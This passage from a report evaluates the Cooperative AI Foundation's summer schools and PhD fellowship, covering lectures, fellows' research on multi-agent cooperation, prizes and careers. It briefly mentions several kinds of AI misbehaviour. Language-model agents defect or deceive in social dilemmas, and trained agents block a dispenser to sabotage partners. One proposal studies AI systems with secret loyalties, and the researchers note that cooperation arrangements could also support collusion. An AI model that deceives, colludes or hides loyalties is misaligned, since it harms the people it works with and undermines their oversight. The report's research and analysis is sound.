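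Lanctot argued in his lecture that researchers should stop modelling other agents as perfectly rational adversaries. Real agents have mixed motives, adapt to each other and try to work out how others think. *Game of Thoughts*, by Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), presents a method with this aim, to which Lanctot and Larson contributed. A language model plays against itself to simulate how a game might go, much as people reason about what others expect them to do. In auctions and resource-division tests, this produced stronger strategies that were harder to exploit.

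### Collective decisions and generative social choice

Social choice is the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options, such as the candidates in an election. Procaccia, of Harvard University, lectured in 2025 on generative social choice, in which AI writes new options to fit what people want. Shah, of the University of Toronto, covered a similar approach in 2026.

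Suppose a town has to decide whether to close a street to cars. Half the residents want it closed because children walk to school there, and the other half want it open because the shops need deliveries. A vote between these options would leave half the town unhappy. In a generative process, the residents explain their reasons in their own words. A language model then drafts proposals meant to satisfy both groups, such as closing the street except for early-morning deliveries. The residents can rate the drafts, or a model can predict their ratings, and the language model can use the ratings to revise the proposals.

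This may produce a popular compromise that nobody had thought to put on the ballot. But a model could write any number of proposals, and people can rate only a few. The process therefore depends on how well the model predicts their views, and whoever runs it has some influence over which compromises it offers. A real vote on the final proposal would catch some prediction errors but wouldn't reveal better proposals that the model never wrote.

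Shah suggested that the approach could also help AI agents with conflicting goals. In Anna and Ben's game, a model might find a third plan worth 2 to each user. This seems a natural compromise, but either assistant could still hold out for 3. Oesterheld told Filan that adding ways to reach good equilibria often adds equilibria to choose from, which typically makes the problem harder.

At the 2025 school, Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, discussed policymaking with Agnew, of the Collective Intelligence Project. One of their examples was a way to deal with fake adverts without censoring them, by slowing down the connection to servers that host the harmful material. A representative group had developed the idea in an online deliberation.

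### Norms, law and multi-agent security

Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics and a CAIF trustee, gave her 2024 lecture on normative intelligence. Two years earlier, in a seminar in CAIF's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, she had argued that human cooperation depends on the ability to recognise a group's rules and help maintain them. On this view, an agent that knows one group's rules but can't learn another's would be a poor cooperator.

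Kolt, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, lectured in 2026 on designing AI systems to follow the law. He said AI agents are already becoming subjects, users and producers of law, and asked why increasingly powerful systems would comply with it. Tan, of the National University of Singapore, spoke about a future in which many organisations deploy AI agents for different purposes. Her research covers institutions such as automated negotiation and market intermediaries. For an earlier seminar in the foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* series, she planned to argue that efficiency alone is a poor basis for designing these institutions, and that designers also need a fuller account of human values.

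Schroeder de Witt's 2025 lecture covered security threats that arise or worsen when agents interact. Ammann, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, discussed gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people could slowly lose their part in decisions at every level of society, even without any sudden advance in AI.

Other lectures focused on measuring how agents behave. Tilli, who worked for CAIF at the time, distinguished an agent's capabilities (what it can do) from its dispositions (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so, and a test of capability alone would miss the difference. In 2026 Jin, of the University of Toronto, presented research on why language-model agents sometimes fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, and on the roles of communication, deception and moral reasoning.

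Hammond, CAIF's research director, advised participants on choosing research problems in both 2025 and 2026. According to the foundation, he asked them to consider how future AI progress might change a problem's importance, and whether their results could also cause harm. He recommended work on multi-agent evaluations, collusion and "agentic inequality", or unequal access to capable AI agents.

### From lectures to projects

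Participants have been able to present their own work since the first school. The practical part was larger by 2025, when every speaker held office hours for informal group conversations and participants had time for one-to-one meetings, gave short talks and presented posters. They also worked in teams on problems such as gradual disempowerment and how to measure an agent's tendency to cooperate. *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025) describes this teamwork as a challenge in the final session. Chacon-Chamorro's group proposed measuring truthfulness by looking at which relevant facts an agent leaves out.

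That year CAIF also used Pol.is, an online tool for finding where a group agrees. Participants wrote statements about cooperative AI and voted on each other's. CAIF reports that participants broadly agreed that "It's better for AI systems to be cautiously cooperative than overly trusting", but were divided on whether AI systems will need explicit rules about when to cooperate. It published no vote totals with these examples. The agreement may not mean much, because few people would defend being "overly" trusting. The question about explicit rules is more useful, and resembles the one Hadfield had addressed a year earlier, whether agents should follow fixed rules or learn to recognise the norms around them.

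In 2026 project work took up the second half of the school. Each team developed a proposal for a research project, a policy project or a research tool. Tilli, who had since moved to the organisation Allelo, opened this work with a workshop on theory of change, an account of how a project would lead to its intended benefits. Later in the week Hammond led a session on research methods. The teams also red-teamed their ideas, deliberately looking for weaknesses, before completing their proposals. One proposal was about how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents, and another was about how well language models can predict a person's preferences when voting on that person's behalf.

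The school's lectures also became more advanced. On its *Events* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) describes only the 2026 edition as an advanced programme, but the change began earlier. CAIF promised new lecture topics in both 2024 and 2025, and suggested that participants learn the basics beforehand from its online curriculum.

More project work left less time for lectures. The 2023 schedule had 15 speaker slots, while CAIF reports ten talks in 2025 and seven in 2026. None of the 2026 talks was mainly about security or gradual disempowerment, but participants could watch the 2025 lectures on CAIF's YouTube channel.

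## What participants and fellows have done since

### What participants and fellows say

After the 2024 summer school, 74 per cent of attendees said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Tilli's summary of CAIF's impact report gives this figure, but not the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The figure could represent 14 of 19 respondents or 37 of 50. Nineteen answers would be weak evidence about the whole group, especially if the keenest participants were the most likely to reply.

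Higher motivation also doesn't necessarily lead to a change of career. People often leave an enjoyable week full of plans, and whether they carry them out depends on jobs, funding and supervisors. The figure could also understate the school's value, because CAIF selects participants partly for their motivation. Someone who had already decided to work in the field could truthfully answer that the school made no difference, even if it taught them a lot.

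Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral student who attended the 2025 school, published an account of it two days after it ended. Chacon-Chamorro was most struck by the community and came home with new collaborations, though it was too early to know whether they would lead to anything. The team exercise on truthfulness also raised a question relevant to Chacon-Chamorro's thesis. An agent might leave out a fact for strategic reasons, for safety or by accident, so an evaluator would have to notice the omission and work out the reason for it. The research project, on how groups of agents keep cooperating through disruption, was already well under way by then, and a paper had covered the first two of its four stages.

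Niklas Lauffer, a PhD Fellow from the 2025 cohort, also valued the community most. In an interview for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* in July 2026, he said it can be hard to find people working on similar problems because the field is small. The fellows met at conferences, kept in touch over Zoom and gave each other feedback. CAIF had asked what he enjoyed most, which doesn't invite criticism, but his answer is still informative because he could have named the funding instead.

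### Training agents for unfamiliar partners

Lauffer's main paper from the fellowship period, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), deals with agents that work well with copies of themselves but badly with other agents. In competitive games, researchers can fix such weaknesses by training an adversary to exploit them. This method fails in cooperative games because the adversary can lower the score by refusing to cooperate, which the paper calls self-sabotage.

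Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and both get the score shown below.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary would always block the way, so the agent would get −1 whatever it did and learn nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to strategies that are the best reply to something the agent might do. Blocking is never the best reply, so the adversary has to keep left or right. If the agent always keeps left, the adversary keeps right, and the agent learns to vary its behaviour. Choosing each side half the time guarantees the agent an average of 0.5 against any partner under the same restriction.

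To enforce the rule during training, the researchers give the adversary a partner called a manipulator, which they discard once training ends. The adversary learns only to score as highly as possible with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that the habits the adversary picks up will expose weaknesses in the agent. This is a form of opponent shaping, the subject of Foerster's 2023 lecture.

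They tested the method in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare meals together. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary the method found. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, as a human partner easily might.

The researchers also used the method to train pairs of agents with different strategies. In the same kitchen, these agents scored 240 even with partners they hadn't trained to work with. Agents from two earlier methods scored 2 or less in that test because they blocked the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing a dish. In a coin-collecting game, however, the new agents' score fell from 0.98 in training to 0.25 under one type of attack. All the tests used small simulated games, so it is unclear how well the method would work for language-model agents.

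The paper appeared ten months after CAIF announced its first fellows. According to the acknowledgements, Lauffer's two sources of support were the CAIF fellowship and a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

Claude Formanek, another 2025 fellow, also studies unfamiliar partners, but he uses offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything out. This is useful when experiments would be expensive or dangerous. It is harder when other agents are involved, because the recordings don't show how those agents would have responded to different behaviour.

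*Molten Pot*, his benchmark for this problem, uses five game worlds from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot test suite, 47 social scenarios and about a terabyte of recorded play. It has three kinds of test:

- The agent trains and plays in a single scenario, with the same group of other agents throughout.
- The agent trains on recordings from every scenario in a game world and must cope with different partners without being told which kind it has met.
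- The agent plays in scenarios missing from its training data, for example with a new role or with partners that demand more before they reciprocate.

In the benchmark's first results, four standard algorithms could earn high scores but often failed when the social situation changed, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Benchmarking Offline RL in Mixed-Motive Social Settings* (2026). High scores on familiar scenarios are therefore a poor guide to how such agents would behave among strangers.

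The fellowship may have influenced the subject of Molten Pot. When CAIF selected Formanek, he was studying how agents learn cooperative skills from recordings. Molten Pot moves to mixed-motive settings, which CAIF considers more important than settings where all agents share a goal. Formanek held the fellowship for the last year of his PhD and submitted his thesis in January 2026, so CAIF probably supported at least part of the work. But he might have moved to mixed-motive settings anyway, since he had already published several papers on offline learning with multiple agents.

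### Promises that others can check

Nathaniel Sauerberg works on safe Pareto improvements. In the original proposal, to know that the other side's representative was following its altered instructions, each side would need to see how that representative reasons. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that an outsider can check just by watching what happens. Courts could enforce such promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

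Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Instead, they agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. They also agree in advance what they will do for each pair of choices.

| Choices | Original result | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
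| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The two games therefore have the same structure, and the countries should make the same choices in both. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but this formula gives −4.)

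The extra value comes from the rest of the route, which the countries would otherwise have left out of the dispute. Controlling all of it is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Suppose the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announce". They then hold a public draw that gives the first country the whole route with probability 2/3 and the second country the whole route with probability 1/3:

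First country: 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5

Second country: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2

War is still possible under the agreement. If both countries write "navy", they can reach −4 by drawing lots, with an even chance of joint control or fighting. A milder penalty would be kinder but, as with Anna and Ben's fallback, it might encourage both sides to hold out. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war because it lost a draw, so the example works better for software or for companies under a contract.

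Sauerberg and Oesterheld also studied how hard it is to find such agreements. A computer can quickly determine whether an improvement exists when the parties can use lotteries, as here. If they can only promise not to take certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The fellowship probably contributed less to this paper than to Lauffer's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld presented it at a workshop in May 2025, only four months after CAIF announced the first fellows. The paper is 28 pages long, with many pages of proofs, so they may have done much of the work before the announcement.

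### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

Emanuel Tewolde studies which arrangements get AI agents to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, and told each model to maximise its own points. Without any such arrangement, the five newer models almost always defected, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

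The researchers then added four arrangements. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners but can see how those partners behaved before. The other two, mediation and contracts, both solve Anna and Ben's prisoner's dilemma.

A mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates for both assistants if both delegate, and defects for an assistant that delegates alone. If Ben's assistant delegates, Anna gets 3 if hers also delegates and 1 if it defects. If Ben's assistant doesn't delegate, Anna gets the same whether hers delegates or defects. So delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better.

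A contract can change the payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other side does. Suppose an assistant that defects against a cooperator must pay the other side 3. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation between rational players if the games are likely enough to continue. Reputation also requires that players can see far enough into their partners' histories. In practice, the results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

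| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own history only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common, as they might if users switched to them. Without an arrangement, this drives out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that fail to cooperate when cooperating would benefit them. This is encouraging because it means competition between AI products need not make them less cooperative if the rules are good.

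Reputation did badly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. People seem to be better at rewarding good behaviour, so a review system that works in human markets may not work for AI agents.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, although the averages draw on more than 50,000 decisions. The games were also short and simple. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements, so equilibrium selection is still a problem. The researchers acknowledge that the same arrangements could also support collusion.

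The acknowledgements list the PhD fellowship as part of Tewolde's support. They also list separate CAIF funding for both research groups involved, led by Vincent Conitzer and Zhijing Jin, so it's hard to say how much of the work depended on the fellowship. The work has since grown into a wider research agenda for comparing such arrangements, which Tewolde describes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. The agenda includes a study of whether language models cooperate more when they learn that their partner is similar to them.

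### Prizes at the 2026 school

PhD Fellows won most of the main prizes at the 2026 summer school. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the award for best project to Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Akash Agrawal, who were already fellows, and Alessandro Veneri. Their proposal asked whether changing what each side knows in a two-player bargaining game could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

Formanek won best poster for Molten Pot. The runners-up were Agrawal, for *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, and Sauerberg, for *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Fellows therefore took six of the seven winning places for projects and top posters, although only four of the 45 participants are known to have been fellows.

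The posters are poor evidence of what the school achieved, because they reported earlier work. Sauerberg's paper was more than a year old, and Formanek had presented Molten Pot at a CAIF seminar in May. The winning project came out of the school, but it extended a subject Sauerberg had studied for at least a year. The prizes mainly show how much the two programmes overlap, and by 2026 the school was partly a meeting place for people CAIF already supported.

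Two of the honourable mentions went to people who weren't PhD Fellows. One went to Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who had worked on AI representatives for public deliberation at the CAIF-funded Cape Town research fellowship earlier that year. The other went to Botao "Amber" Hu for a poster arguing that language-model agents lack the stable identity that reputation systems need.

### Careers

By July 2026 Lauffer had finished his PhD at Berkeley and was about to join Google DeepMind as a research scientist. He planned to work on safety guarantees for language-model agents that act in the real world, and he sees interaction between agents as a critical part of that problem. His move is the clearest case of a fellow taking relevant expertise to a leading AI company.

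Other fellows have helped to train newcomers. Formanek was a research manager at the Cape Town programme and Ratip Emin Berker was an assistant mentor there, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). These roles gave them experience of supervising research, but they don't show demand for fellows outside CAIF's network, because CAIF helped to pay for the programme. Formanek also worked in industry, as a research engineer at the AI company InstaDeep, according to Manifund, a funding platform that raised money for the programme.

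Chandler Smith was already a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) when it selected him as a fellow, so his continued work there is not a result of the fellowship. By November 2026, CAIF also listed him at the University of Oxford and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He was due to speak that month on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

It is too early to judge the careers of many other fellows. According to biographies in the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, at least five of the 16 fellows in the first cohort were master's students or in the first two years of a PhD in January 2025. Most of them wouldn't normally have finished a doctorate by the end of 2026.

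### How much the programmes contributed

Both programmes choose people who are already able and interested in the field, so many would probably have done well without CAIF. That applies especially to the 2026 school, which required previous written work on the subject.

Lauffer, for example, could probably have completed the same PhD without the fellowship, though perhaps with fewer colleagues to discuss it with. The CV on his website lists a 2023 paper on coordination that he wrote with four of his five co-authors on the later paper, including Michael Dennis, who now works at Google DeepMind. He had also written a paper on cooperation between language models with CAIF's Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton, and he led the technical work on coordination for CAIF's report on multi-agent risks. His NSF stipend would have counted towards CAIF's $40,000 ceiling on living costs.

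The fellowship could have made a larger difference to someone with a PhD place but no stipend, or to someone choosing between cooperative AI and another subject. Readers can't tell these cases from Lauffer's using success stories alone. A comparison with rejected applicants would help, but CAIF has published none. The fairest comparison would use applicants who narrowly missed selection, since they should be most similar to the fellows.

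Even that comparison would be weak at first. Suppose 10 of the 14 fellows in the 2026 cohort were still working on cooperative AI in five years, compared with 7 of the 14 applicants ranked just below them. Even if the fellowship had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear more than four times in ten. CAIF would need to combine several cohorts, or ask applicants what they would do without its support and check later what they did.

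CAIF acknowledges that it can't yet measure its long-term impact. Tilli writes that its work typically takes years to produce measurable results, and that the first impact report therefore focuses on activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. This is a fair answer for the fellowship, whose first members have had less than two years of support, but it is less convincing for the summer school. Participants from 2023 have had more than three years to change jobs, start a PhD or publish in the field, and CAIF could already count how many have done so.
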